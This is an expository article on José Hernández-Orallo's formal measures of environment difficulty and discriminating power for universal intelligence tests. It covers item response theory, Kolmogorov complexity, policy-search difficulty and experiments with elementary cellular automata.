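# Hernández-Orallo's formal account of environment difficulty and discriminating power in intelligence tests

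## What a test needs to know about its environments

"On environment difficulty and discriminating power" is a 2015 paper by José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, on how to grade the tasks in an intelligence test. In each task, a test-taker acts, observes what happens and collects rewards. Hernández-Orallo wants to measure how hard a task is and how well it separates able test-takers from less able ones, in a way that works for people, animals and computer programs. He considers a task easy if many simple ways of behaving score well in it, however complicated the task itself is. He first set out the definitions and an experiment in a 2013 preprint, *Complexity distribution of agent policies*. The journal version adds a second example, with predators and prey, and estimates some of the curves differently, so its numbers may not match the preprint's.

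### Items and their curves

Psychologists call one question or task in a test an item. Item response theory (IRT) is the branch of psychometrics that gives every item a curve, which shows the result to expect from a test-taker at each level of ability. For items with only right and wrong answers, a common choice is the three-parameter logistic model:

p(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here p(θ) is the probability that a test-taker of ability θ answers correctly. The parameter c is the success rate from guessing, such as a quarter on a four-option multiple-choice question. The difficulty b is the ability at which p(θ) is halfway between c and 1. The discrimination a determines the curve's slope at that point, where it reaches its maximum of a(1 − c)/4.

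The preprint's example has a = 1.5, b = 3 and c = 0.1. The curve is steepest at ability 3, where its slope is 1.5 × 0.9 / 4, or about 0.34, and the chance of a right answer is 0.55. At zero ability the chance is 0.1 + 0.9/(1 + e^4.5), or about 0.11, barely better than guessing.

An item like this is informative about some test-takers and nearly useless for others. Between ability 2 and ability 4, the chance of success rises from 0.26 to 0.84, so a right answer is good evidence that the test-taker is nearer the upper end. Between 0 and 1 it rises only from 0.11 to 0.14, and between 5 and 6 from 0.96 to 0.99. The item therefore discriminates well only near one ability level. An item with a gentler slope covers a wider range of abilities but provides less information about each. Adaptive tests use this by having a computer pick the next item, after each answer, from the range where the test-taker's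 ability is still in doubt.

When an item is scored on a continuous scale, psychometricians often replace the logistic curve with a straight line, X(θ) = z + λθ + ε, where z is the expected score at zero ability, λ is the slope and ε is the measurement error. The line implies that the item discriminates equally well at every ability level. This can hold only over a limited range if the score has a minimum and a maximum, as rewards usually do, and Hernández-Orallo notes that the logistic curve may then be the better model.

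This requires knowing a, b and c. Psychometricians estimate them by giving the item to people whose ability they know from earlier tests, so the reasoning is circular. In practice, the field gradually got around this by starting from informal judgements of people and tasks and refining them with each round of results, but the procedure never explains why an item is hard. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, add that a difficulty estimated this way is relative to the population that supplied the data. That may be tolerable for schoolchildren, but with machines it is unclear which programs would make up the population, and a task that people find very hard can be trivial for a program.

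### Agents, environments and the length of programs

Working out a task's difficulty from the task itself requires a formal description of it. The usual one comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from rewards. At each step, an agent (the test-taker) sends an action, and an environment (the task) returns an observation and a numerical reward. A policy is the rule that determines the agent's next action from the history of actions, observations and rewards. Formally, the agent is its policy, written π, and the environment is written μ.

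Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the scheme with a game of two coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up and wins a dollar if right. With fair coins, always guessing one wins half the rounds and always guessing two wins a quarter. A player who suspects the coins are biased might count the heads and adjust. That policy takes longer to write down and, with fair coins, does no better than always guessing one.

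The preprint's definition also allows for multiple agents. An environment consists of a state space, a rule that determines the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions, rules that determine observations and rewards, and the set of participating agents. This covers both a board game with opponents and a maze with a single agent.

The other ingredient is a measure of complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

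K_U(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

U is the machine that runs the program p, and l(p) is the program's length. A million alternating ones and zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, but a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself. A different universal machine changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on x. This constant hardly matters for long objects but can outweigh everything else for short ones. No algorithm computes K in general, so researchers approximate it, often by compressing the object and measuring the output's length. Another substitute is Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of the program's running time to its length and is computable.

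The universal distribution uses K to give each object x the weight 2^(−K(x)). An object whose K is 5 bits gets 1/32, and one whose K is 15 bits gets 1/32,768. The distribution is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses.

### A definition that nobody can administer

Legg and Hutter put these pieces together. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and write it as

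Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent with policy π. E is the set of all environments that a computer can in principle simulate, chance included, and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ over an endless run. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment under the universal distribution. The weights cannot all be equal because there are infinitely many environments. The cap on total reward keeps the endless sum finite without the usual method of discounting later rewards at a fixed rate. Any fixed rate limits how far ahead the agent has reason to plan. At a rate of 0.95, that limit is about 20 steps, and some tasks require planning further ahead.

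This definition is clear enough, but Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that it is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. There are infinitely many environments, each run is endless, and K is not computable. The score also depends on the reference machine U, since an environment that is simple on one machine may be less simple on another.

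The natural remedy is to draw a finite number of environments at random, favouring the simple ones, and stop each run after a set number of steps. Legg and Veness did this with random programs in a tiny programming language and scored agents by their average reward. But many environments drawn this way are useless as test items. One example is an environment that gives the same reward whatever the agent does. Its program is short, so it is also highly probable on many reference machines. Another example gives rewards at random, so no policy can be expected to beat any other. In IRT terms, both have flat curves and do not distinguish between agents. Legg and Veness discarded sampled programs that lacked instructions for reading input or writing output, but this removes only the crudest cases. Favouring simple environments makes the problem worse, since Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that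 about 16 of the simplest would carry about 95% of the total weight.

Interaction creates another problem, which written tests do not have. A wrong answer on a written test leaves the next question unchanged, but in an environment each action affects what comes next. One early mistake, made before the agent has had a chance to learn anything, can lead to a region where rewards stay low permanently. Luck on the first move can therefore make a very able agent score like a poor one, or a poor agent score like a very able one. The cap on rewards does not prevent this, because an environment that gives a reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for every later action still satisfies it.

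### The repairs of 2010

One solution is to admit only ergodic environments, in which an agent can always recover from a bad decision. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe rejected this because many real situations offer no second chance, and they expected agents guaranteed one to become greedier and less reflective. They instead proposed a weaker condition, that environments be reward-sensitive. This means that after any sequence of actions, there are still two continuations of equal and limited length that earn different total rewards. An agent can still make a mistake it can't recover from, but its later choices continue to affect its reward. Draughts fails this condition because some positions are lost whatever the player does. It would pass if a loss in 45 moves scored better than a loss in 25.

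Reward sensitivity guarantees that an agent's actions affect its rewards, but not that more capable agents do better. For example, an environment might offer two doors at every step, with the reward placed behind one of them according to a sequence of digits that looks random. This environment is reward-sensitive, yet an agent that can't work out the sequence will do no better than chance. The condition rules out dead ends, but discriminating power still has to be measured.

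If all rewards are positive, every agent's total grows with time, even a random agent's, so a high score may only reflect a long test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore let rewards range from −1 to 1 and call an environment balanced if an agent acting at random has an expected reward of exactly 0. In one of their examples, a robot faces three cells with a button below each. One cell holds a white ball, another holds a black ball, and the third is empty. Pressing the button below the white ball earns 1, the black ball −1, and the empty cell 0. The environment picks at random among four of the six possible arrangements, two of which have the white ball in the first cell. A robot that always presses the first button averages 1/2, and one that always presses the second or always presses the third averages −1/4. Random pressing averages 0, so the environment is balanced, even though a robot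 that looked for the white ball and pressed its button would earn 1 every time.

The last repair makes the test adapt to the agent and lets it stop at any moment with a usable score. The test begins with environments of complexity 1 and allows a microsecond in each. The time allowance grows by half after each environment, passing one second after 35, so an agent of any speed eventually gets time to act. The complexity level ξ moves with the average reward r just earned, from ξ to ξ + ξr/2. An agent at level 10 that earns 0.6 goes up to 13; if it then earns −0.2, it drops to 11.7. No environment appears twice, and the final score is the mean reward over all of them. Tying the size of the step to the reward also keeps an agent from cheating by repeatedly failing by a small margin, dropping to an easier level and collecting high rewards there.

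Adapting in this way makes sense only if the level measures difficulty, and this is the 2010 test's weakest point. Its level is the complexity of the environment's own program, which is the program's length plus the logarithm of its slowest response. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe held that an environment with a short program will look easy, but they knew that one with a long program may be easy too. They describe an environment with two possible actions in which one sequence of n actions leads to a complicated region and all others lead to trivial ones. Its program is long because it has to contain the complicated region, but an agent that acts at random will miss that region with probability (2^n − 1)/2^n, which for ten actions is 1,023 in 1,024. The claim that short programs look easy is also open to doubt, because very simple rules can, according to the preprint, generate extremely intricate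 games and conjectures.

### People against Q-learning

A year later, in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) reported an early trial of this approach on people. They gave the same test to 20 people and to Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning program that keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each situation. Each environment was a small network of cells. Two figures named Good and Evil moved through it, both following the same repeating list of moves. Good left positive rewards behind, and Evil left negative ones. The test-taker could see the whole network but had to work out which figure was which and where Good would go next.

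The test had seven environments, with three to nine cells. The smallest lasted 20 steps and the largest 80. All seven together took 350 steps, or about 20 minutes for a person. The people were doctoral students and staff of a university department, aged 20 to 50. They saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a skull and crossbones would have revealed which symbol was Evil. Q-learning was also run on each person's set of seven environments, so the people and Q-learning each did 140 runs. The test left out the adaptive part and gave everyone the same progression of sizes.

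Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, with standard deviations of 0.122 and 0.150. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.506), and neither was the effect of the number of cells (P = 0.877). Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blamed the test rather than concluding that Q-learning was as intelligent as people. They pointed out that they had tuned the program's two settings by trying 400 combinations on environments of this kind. In a retrospective, *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) add that the environments were small and free of noise, that Good and Evil never reacted to the test-taker, and that people could not reuse in one exercise what they had learned in another. These explanations are plausible, but they rest on a prior belief that people are more intelligent than Q-learning, so the verdict on the test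 relies on the kind of informal judgement from which psychometrics had to start.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also applied the measure of difficulty in this experiment. They compressed the list of moves that drives Good and Evil and used the compressed length as the environment's complexity. One list of 26 moves, for example, compressed to a length of 19. Higher complexity went with lower reward, with significant correlations of −0.444 for Q-learning and −0.257 for people. Squaring these correlations shows that complexity accounted for about 20% of the variation in the program's results and 7% in the people's. Some of the remaining variation must be luck, given runs as short as 20 steps. When the researchers analysed each network size separately, the correlation was significant at all seven sizes for Q-learning but at only two for people.

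In the preprint, Hernández-Orallo calls the approximation of difficulty in these tests "not satisfactory". It describes the environment's rules, but a test-taker can score without reproducing them. Insa Cabrera's *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), the master's thesis behind the prototype, reports runs that illustrate this. He wrote a "trivial follower", a program that moves to Good's cell if it can reach it and otherwise wanders at random while avoiding Evil. The follower is told from the start which figure is Good, whereas Q-learning has to learn everything from rewards. In a network of eight cells, over 10,000 steps, the follower averaged about 0.5. Q-learning rose slowly to about 0.625, a program that could see Good's next move in advance reached 0.83, and random play stayed at 0. The follower does not use the list of moves, so its instructions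 would be just as short if that list were ten times as complex.

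## Difficulty as the search for a good enough policy

As the trivial follower showed, the complexity of an environment can be a poor measure of its difficulty. In the preprint, Hernández-Orallo considers two alternatives that relate more closely to what the test-taker does: the complexity of the actions that earn the most reward, and the complexity of the policy that chooses them.

### Environment, actions or policy

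All three measures apply to a run of t steps. The complexity of the environment, K(μ), covers its states, its rules and any other agents in it, but leaves out the agent under test. The complexity of the simplest optimal action sequence is

h(μ) = min K(α), over all action sequences α that earn the maximum reward

and the best-policy difficulty is

ħ(μ) = min K(π), over all policies π that earn the maximum reward

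An action sequence is a fixed list, such as "left, left, right", whereas a policy can respond to what the agent observes.

Hernández-Orallo proves that neither h nor ħ can exceed the complexity of the environment by much:

h(μ) ≤ K(μ) + K(t) + c

ħ(μ) ≤ K(μ) + K(t) + c

K(t) is the number of bits needed to specify the length of the run, which is at most a few dozen even for a billion steps. The constant c does not depend on the environment.

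The proof for h describes a program that meets the bound. The program contains the shortest description of the environment and uses it to simulate every possible sequence of t actions. It adds up the rewards and prints a sequence with the highest total. The program's length is K(μ) + K(t) plus a fixed amount for the instructions, so the simplest optimal sequence is at most that complex. The proof for ħ is similar, since an agent could run the same calculation before its first move and then play the result. Both proofs assume a deterministic environment whose rules and reward totals a program can compute. They also rely on K not counting running time, because with two possible actions at each step, 300 steps give 2^300 sequences to simulate.

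K(μ) gives upper bounds on h and ħ, because a simple environment cannot have a complex optimal solution, but it gives no lower bound, because a complex environment can have a very simple one. The upper bounds are also loose. Hernández-Orallo's experiment uses cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change by a fixed rule, and he estimates that a full description of one of these environments would take at least a few thousand bits. The policies he tried in them have at most 20 instructions from a set of six, or about 52 bits. If the description assumes the general machinery and counts only the rule, K(μ) cannot exceed 8 bits, because there are 256 rules. Neither figure is much use for ranking these environments by difficulty.

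One of his examples shows how the three candidate measures of difficulty differ. An environment shows the agent an incompressible string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and gives the best reward for repeating each digit. Over 1,000 steps, the environment's description has to contain the string, so K(μ) is at least about 1,000 bits. The optimal action sequence is the same string, so h is also about 1,000 bits. But the policy "repeat what you see" takes only a few instructions, regardless of the length of the run. Only ħ matches the intuition that this task is easy. Policies are also more convenient to study because they do not grow with the length of the run, and they can distinguish agents that make identical moves but follow policies of very different complexity.

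Chess is a harder case for all three measures because its rules are short and the opponent might be a short deterministic program. A short policy could then play optimally by simulating every line of play and choosing the quickest win. All three measures would rate this task as easy, although the calculation could take far longer than any player has. Hernández-Orallo accepts that finding the quickest win is not trivial even for someone who knows the rules and the opponent's moves, and that the bounds fail for measures such as Levin's Kt, which count running time. In the preprint, a short policy counts as simple even if it is impossibly slow, but he later added computing steps to his definition of difficulty.

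### A near miss can be much simpler

ħ depends only on the best policies, so those that score slightly less do not affect it. Hernández-Orallo illustrates this with an imaginary environment whose best policy has complexity 30, while others of complexity 14 do almost as well. Here ħ is 30, yet under the universal distribution each of the simpler policies is 2^16, or 65,536, times as probable as the best one. ħ is also hard to estimate from a sample, because a single new policy can change it. In the cellular-automaton experiment, it rose from 7 to 15 for one environment when the sample grew.

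One repair is to keep looking for the shortest policy but require only a good enough score. In the follow-up note *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), Hernández-Orallo defines difficulty as the length of the shortest policy whose expected result is within a fixed tolerance of a perfect score. He argues that difficulty makes no sense without such a threshold. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues use nearly the same definition for tasks such as translation and school mathematics. They define task complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score, and note that 90% accuracy may require far less information than 100%.

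The preprint's main measure also lowers the bar, but it takes account of every policy that clears it, not just the shortest.

### Counting the draws

Imagine someone who looks for a good policy by drawing policies at random and trying each one. The harder the task, the more draws this should take. To make the idea precise, Hernández-Orallo gives each policy π in a population Ω the probability

w(π) = 2^(−K(π)) / Σ 2^(−K(π′)), where the sum runs over all policies π′ in Ω

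This is the universal distribution applied to policies, with the weights scaled to add up to 1. A draw counts as a success if the policy's reward is at least

R_mean + (1 − γ)(R_max − R_mean)

R_max is the highest reward that any policy in Ω earns, R_mean is the average over Ω, and γ is the tolerance, between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the maximum reward is enough, and at γ = 1 an average reward is enough. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, does not change which policies succeed. But adding many low-reward policies to Ω can, because it lowers R_mean and therefore the threshold.

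N(γ) is the smallest number of draws that gives at least an even chance of one success or more, and the difficulty at that tolerance is

D(γ) = log2 N(γ)

The logarithm puts difficulty on the same scale as K, in bits, so each extra bit means twice as many draws. The 50% chance is a convention. If successes are rare, requiring a 90% chance instead would multiply N by about 3.3 and add about 1.7 to every D, without changing the order of the environments.

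At zero tolerance, Hernández-Orallo connects this measure to ħ. If π* is the simplest optimal policy, then

N(0) ≤ 2^K(π*) × Σ 2^(−K(π))

To see why, let w be the probability of drawing π* in one try. The probability that N draws with replacement all miss π* is (1 − w)^N, which falls below a half by the time N reaches 1/w, the right-hand side of the bound. The definition of N uses draws without replacement, but the bound still holds because removing failed policies only improves the odds of drawing π*.

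Since K(π*) is ħ, the upper bound on D(0) is ħ plus the logarithm of the sum. The sum is at most 1 for prefix complexity, a version of K in which no program is the beginning of another, as Vitányi (2020) explains in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*. In that case D(0) never exceeds ħ. Cruder approximations of K can make the sum larger. A sum of 8, for example, would add 3 to the bound.

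An invented example shows how much the tolerance can matter. The maximum reward is 1 and the average is 0.5. The only optimal policy has complexity 10. Another policy, of complexity 4, scores 0.95, and all the others score below 0.95. The weights 2^(−K) sum to 1, and policies are drawn with replacement.

At γ = 0 the threshold is 1, so a draw succeeds with probability 2^(−10), or 1/1,024. The chance that every draw has failed first falls below a half at the 710th draw, so N is 710 and D is about 9.5. By comparison, ħ is 10 and the bound allows 1,024 draws. At γ = 0.1 the threshold is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, and both policies succeed. The probability of success rises to 1/16 + 1/1,024, or about 0.063, so N drops to 11 and D to about 3.5. Lowering the threshold by a tenth of the gap between the maximum and the average therefore makes the search about 65 times shorter.

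D also depends on how many good policies there are. If 64 policies of complexity 10 earned the maximum, ħ would still be 10. But a single draw would succeed with probability 64/1,024, so N(0) would be 11 and D(0) about 3.5.

### Learners do not search blindly

A learner that finds a promising policy usually adjusts it rather than starting over. It may also rule out some policies by thinking ahead. Hernández-Orallo raises this objection himself and concedes that blind search is a debatable assumption.

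He replies that there are infinitely many ways to improve a policy, and each would lead to a different measure of difficulty. For example, policies might be strings of bits that a learner changes one bit at a time. Difficulty could then be the length of the shortest path along which the reward never falls, or the number of strings that a systematic search visits before it finds a good one. Both measures would depend on how the strings encode policies. Drawing simple policies first avoids having to choose a way of improving them. It also resembles Levin's universal search, which favours short programs. In the long run, no other search can beat Levin's by more than a constant factor. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the factor grows exponentially with the length of the other search's program and is about 2^100 for a program of 100 bits.

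A game adapted from *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) shows how much blind search can miss. The game has 20 steps with two actions at each, and only one of the 2^20 sequences is entirely correct. In the sparse version, the player earns 1 at the end if the whole sequence is correct and nothing otherwise. In the dense version, each correct action earns 1 until the first mistake.

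In the sparse version, any method must try about half the sequences to have an even chance of success. In the dense version, a player who remembers which actions earned a point needs at most 21 attempts, since every failed attempt reveals at least one more correct action. Yet if sequences are drawn with equal probability, D(0) is about 19.5 in both versions, because each has a single best sequence. Raising the tolerance γ to 0.2 helps only a little. It leaves D at 19.5 in the sparse version and lowers it to 16.5, or about 91,000 draws, in the dense one.

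Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. They too set the standard at an even chance of finding an optimal policy, but for programs that learn. They ran two common learning programs, PPO and DQN, on 155 deterministic environments, most of them from video games. Where the programs succeeded, the amount of experience they needed correlated only weakly with an estimate based solely on the number of possible action sequences (rank correlations of 0.24 for PPO and 0.15 for DQN), but strongly with estimates based on the effective horizon (0.81 and 0.74). The effective horizon is roughly how many steps ahead a learner has to search exhaustively before it can judge the rest by random play. Unlike the number of action sequences, D favours simple policies and allows for near misses, but both measures ignore how rewards along the way can guide the search.

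Random policies may still be useful for measuring difficulty, even if drawing them is a bad way to learn. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, recommend them for this purpose only. They gave thousands of small neural networks random weights and ran them, untrained, on five standard control tasks. In CartPole, which requires balancing a pole on a moving cart, over 3% of the simplest networks succeeded. At a 3% success rate, it takes 23 draws to have an even chance of finding a network that succeeds, which corresponds to a D of about 4.5. Oller and colleagues concluded that the task was too trivial for testing sophisticated learning programs.

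How well such samples predict the difficulty that learners face depends on which statistic is calculated from them. In *Policy Information Capacity*, Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021) compared the average scores of random policies on standard control tasks with the average scores of a range of learning algorithms, and found a correlation of 0.139. Another statistic computed from random policies, which measures how much knowing the policy helps predict whether a run will go nearly as well as possible, had a correlation of 0.807 with the algorithms' scores. These results show that blind sampling can be informative, but they do not settle how well D would predict difficulty, because neither statistic is D.

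Hernández-Orallo's follow-up note gives a better answer than the appeal to Levin's search, which is that a policy may itself be a learner, for instance "try random actions, remember the ones that earned rewards and repeat them". If one run of the dense game included several hundred attempts, a short policy of this kind would score close to the maximum, and D would be low. But this works only if the policy language can express learning from rewards. The language in his experiment cannot, because its programs can look back at earlier observations but not at rewards. He also admits in the note that going through policies one by one may not be the best approach in interactive tasks. D is therefore better understood as a measure of how rare good policies are among simple ones than as a forecast of how long a particular learner will take.

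### The choice of language

D also has K's two main problems, uncomputability and dependence on the programming language. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges both but replies that the dependence is limited to a constant and that methods for approximating K have improved considerably.

The approximations of K are least reliable for very short programs, where Hernández-Orallo needs them most. They can only approach K from above, and Vitányi explains that nobody can tell how far away they still are. If a method misses the regularity in a good policy, that policy gets too little weight and the environment appears harder than it is. Hernández-Orallo compressed programs of at most 20 instructions, but according to *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016), no lossless compression gives reasonable results for very short strings. One of the improved methods he mentions runs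 large numbers of tiny programs and treats the strings they produce most often as the simplest. Vitányi considers this problematic too, because the theorem behind it contains a hidden constant of well over 100 bits, while the complexities researchers estimate with it are mostly below 20.

The constant that separates two languages causes similar trouble, and according to *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012), it can be arbitrarily large in practice. In the invented example above, a language separated from the first by a constant of only 7 bits might have a command that carries out most of the optimal policy, which would cut that policy's complexity from 10 to 3. If other policies become slightly longer, so that the weights still sum to 1, N(0) drops from 710 to 6 and D(0) from 9.5 to 2.6.

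Vergara-Browne and colleagues give a much larger example, in which a 151-kilobyte program with access to a trained language model was enough for strong performance on some of their tasks. Without the model, the program would presumably have to be far longer. Formally, a language that includes the model is just another language, and the constant is about the length of the model, which had at least 3 billion parameters in their experiments.

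Hernández-Orallo's reply therefore works for long policies, and for differences in difficulty that are large compared with the constant. His experiment has neither, and its policy language is not universal, so the theorem does not guarantee that another language would produce similar results. The experiment can still rank environments for someone who searches with that particular language, because it tests the same kind of policies in every environment. Furuta and colleagues ran into the same limitation with neural networks, and describe the dependence on the initial distribution of policies as the biggest weakness of their measures. A ranking of environments would be more convincing if it stayed the same under several quite different policy languages.

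## Response curves and discriminating power, tested on cellular automata

D(γ) gives an environment a separate difficulty for each tolerance γ. Hernández-Orallo inverts this function to get a curve that resembles an item's curve in IRT. He uses the curve to judge how hard the environment is and how well it distinguishes between agents.

### From difficulty to ability

D(γ) starts from a tolerance and gives the number of draws, in bits, for an even chance of success. The inverse function, D⁻¹, starts from a budget of 2^θ draws and gives the smallest tolerance for which that budget is enough. The corresponding reward is

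ℜ(θ) = R_mean + (1 − D⁻¹(θ)) × (R_max − R_mean), for θ ≥ 0

This is the environment response curve, where θ is ability. An agent of ability 0 tries one policy, an agent of ability 3 tries 8 and keeps the best, and an agent of ability 10 tries about a thousand. The curve never falls, because trying more policies cannot make the best one worse. It becomes flat at θ = D(0), where the agent has an even chance of finding the maximum.

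In the earlier invented example, an agent needs 11 draws for an even chance of scoring 0.95 and 710 for an even chance of scoring 1. The curve reaches 0.95 at θ = 3.5, stays there until θ = 9.5 and then jumps to 1, so this environment cannot distinguish an agent that tries 20 policies from one that tries 500.

The curve also has a negative half, for agents that keep the worst policy they draw. Let D_neg(γ) be the base-2 logarithm of the number of draws that gives an even chance of a reward as low as R_min + γ(R_mean − R_min), where R_min is the lowest reward in the population. Then

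ℜ(θ) = R_min + D_neg⁻¹(−θ) × (R_mean − R_min), for θ < 0

At θ = −3, the agent keeps the worst of 8 policies. Hernández-Orallo argues that an agent can score below the average policy only by chance or by trying to score badly. This is reasonable when scores are symmetric around the average, but when most policies score below the average, an agent can do so without trying.

If every reward r becomes 1 − r, the worst policies become the best and the two halves of the curve swap. A single set of runs therefore describes both the original environment and the one with reversed rewards.

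The main difference from IRT is that Hernández-Orallo generates his population instead of recruiting it, which removes IRT's circularity. He can also calculate the curve before anyone takes the test and store it, as psychometricians do with their catalogues of items. The calculation took minutes on a personal computer for the small environments in his experiment.

The drawback is that θ no longer describes a test-taker. In IRT, a person's ability carries over from one item to the next, and the data can show whether people who do well on one item also do well on others. In the environment response curve, θ is the budget of an imaginary blind searcher. One could convert an actual agent's reward into a θ by reading the curve backwards, but the same agent might not get a similar θ in another environment. The experiment did not test this, because it placed no person or learning program on the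 scale.

### An agent on a ring of 21 cells

Hernández-Orallo used elementary cellular automata for his experiment. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1 that all update at once. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, and a rule sets the next value for each, so there are 2^8, or 256, rules. Under rule 184, for example, every 1 moves one cell to the right if the cell there contains 0.

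The experiment joins 21 cells into a ring, fills them alternately with 0s and 1s, and puts an agent in the middle cell. At each step, the agent sees its own cell and both neighbours. It can stay or move one cell left or right, and it can leave its cell alone, flip it, or write a 0 or a 1. The automaton then applies its rule, and the agent receives a reward for each 1 in the other cells. A 1 in an adjacent cell is worth 1/4, and the value halves with each cell further away, up to ten cells on each side. A ring full of 1s is worth just under 1 per step, and the final score is the average reward over 300 steps.

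A policy is a list of 1 to 20 instructions, which the agent runs through once per step. The instructions act on two counters, one for the move and one for the writing, and on a pointer into the record of everything the agent has observed. Of the six available instructions, two move the pointer back or forward, and the other four add either 1 or the recorded digit at the pointer to one of the counters. A single instruction is enough for "move right if the cell on the right contains 1". Three instructions that each add 1 to the writing counter produce an agent that stays where it is and always writes a 1.

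Hernández-Orallo generated 1,900 policies, about 95 of each length, with every instruction chosen at random. He added 100 random-walk agents, which choose each action at random and which the language cannot express. To approximate a policy's complexity, he simplified the program, for example by deleting a "back" followed by a "forward", and then compressed it. This gave complexities from 0 to 20.

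Each unit of complexity here corresponds to about 2.58 bits, because there are six possible instructions. Hernández-Orallo calls this factor irrelevant because it is the same for every policy. It doesn't change the ranking of policies by complexity, but it matters for D, which depends on the weights 2^(−K). Four extra units make a policy 16 times less probable on the scale he used, but would make it 6^4, or 1,296, times less probable if they were converted to bits.

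Hernández-Orallo ran the policies in two main ways. In fresh runs, every policy started with the original ring. In chained runs, each policy inherited the ring left by the previous policy, with a random walk after about every 19 policies. He considers chained runs more realistic because an agent that experiments in the real world usually cannot reset it. Chained runs also reveal traps. Under rule 164, the average score was 0.12 in fresh runs but 0.06 in chained runs, apparently because many policies left few 1s behind and later policies could not easily recover. Under rule 122, the lowest score fell from 0.30 in fresh runs to 0 in chained runs.

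To estimate D, Hernández-Orallo drew samples of every size from the 1,900 policies, with simple policies more likely to be chosen, and counted how many samples failed to reach the threshold. He did this for 101 tolerances and repeated it 400 times. This count estimates the average number of draws needed for a success. When successes are rare, that average is about 1.44 times the number of draws needed for an even chance of success, which would add half a bit to D. He also stopped counting after more than ten successes in a row, which lowers the estimate, so small differences in D mean little. In *On environment difficulty and discriminating power* (2015), he thanks the reviewers for suggesting better approximations of the curves.

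### Spread is not discriminating power

Informally, a task discriminates well if some agents succeed and others fail, so the spread of scores seems a natural measure of discriminating power. By that measure, rule 184 should be the best test item of the four that Hernández-Orallo reports in detail. In new runs, its scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.99, with clusters around 0.05, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95 and almost none between 0.8 and 0.9.

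Much of this follows from the rule, which moves 1s around but never creates or destroys them. An agent that stays put and keeps writing 1s eventually fills the ring, and one that keeps writing 0s empties it. An agent that never writes leaves the number of 1s at 10 out of 21. The scores differ greatly, but the highest- and lowest-scoring agents can differ by a single instruction, since writing a 0 takes two instructions and writing a 1 takes three.

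In chained runs on rule 184, drawing about 12 policies gave an even chance of scoring at least 0.84, and drawing about 29 gave an even chance of scoring 0.97, the highest score observed. The response curve is flat beyond that, so rule 184 can separate an agent that tries 3 policies from one that tries 30, but not one that tries 30 from one that tries 1,000. The spread of scores does not expose this weakness because it does not measure how much search a high score requires.

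Spread also depends on difficulty. If scores lie evenly between the minimum and the maximum, many policies are close to the best and the environment is easy. If scores bunch in the middle, good scores are rare and the environment is hard. A measure of dispersion therefore can't separate difficulty from discriminating power. Random walks are even less informative. Their scores bunched together in all four environments, including rule 184, because an agent that changes its behaviour at every step never follows one strategy long enough to show its effect.

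Hernández-Orallo instead reads discriminating power from the shape of the response curve, with an environment discriminating at the abilities where its curve is steep. Rule 164 gives the clearest example. With 1,900 policies in chained runs, its difficulty was 8.34 at all three tolerances (0.05, 0.10 and 0.25), so the reward jumps at that ability from below 0.39 to about 0.48. The environment therefore separates agents that can try clearly more than about 320 policies from those that can try clearly fewer.

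The preprint gives no single number for discriminating power. IRT has a discrimination parameter, which Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo later applied to AI systems in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018). That parameter is hard to apply to environment response curves because it depends on the slope, and a curve has no finite slope at a vertical jump, however small the jump. One could report the increase in reward between two ability levels, but the result would depend on which levels were chosen.

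### A sample five times as large

To check his estimates, Hernández-Orallo repeated the chained runs with 9,500 generated policies. The table compares the difficulties and the best-policy difficulty ħ for both samples.

| Rule | D(0), 1,900 policies | D(0), 9,500 policies | D(0.25), 1,900 policies | D(0.25), 9,500 policies | ħ, 1,900 policies | ħ, 9,500 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 4.88 | 5.44 | 3.55 | 3.68 | 3 | 5 |
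| 110 | 8.90 | 12.42 | 3.10 | 8.87 | 7 | 15 |
| 122 | 8.01 | 8.73 | 7.38 | 7.55 | 5 | 5 |
| 164 | 8.81 | 10.54 | 8.34 | 9.39 | 7 | 7 |

Hernández-Orallo concludes that D is more robust than ħ, especially at tolerances of 0.05 and 0.10. At zero tolerance, the order of the four environments was the same in both samples, with rule 184 the easiest, followed by 122, 164 and 110. But rules 164 and 110 were only 0.09 apart in the smaller sample, and all four values were higher in the larger one.

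Some increase is to be expected, because the search cannot take more draws than there are policies, which limits D to 10.9 with 1,900 policies and 13.2 with 9,500. Rule 110's 12.42 corresponds to about 5,500 draws, more than half of the larger sample. This value reflects the sample size as well as the environment, and would probably rise again with more policies.

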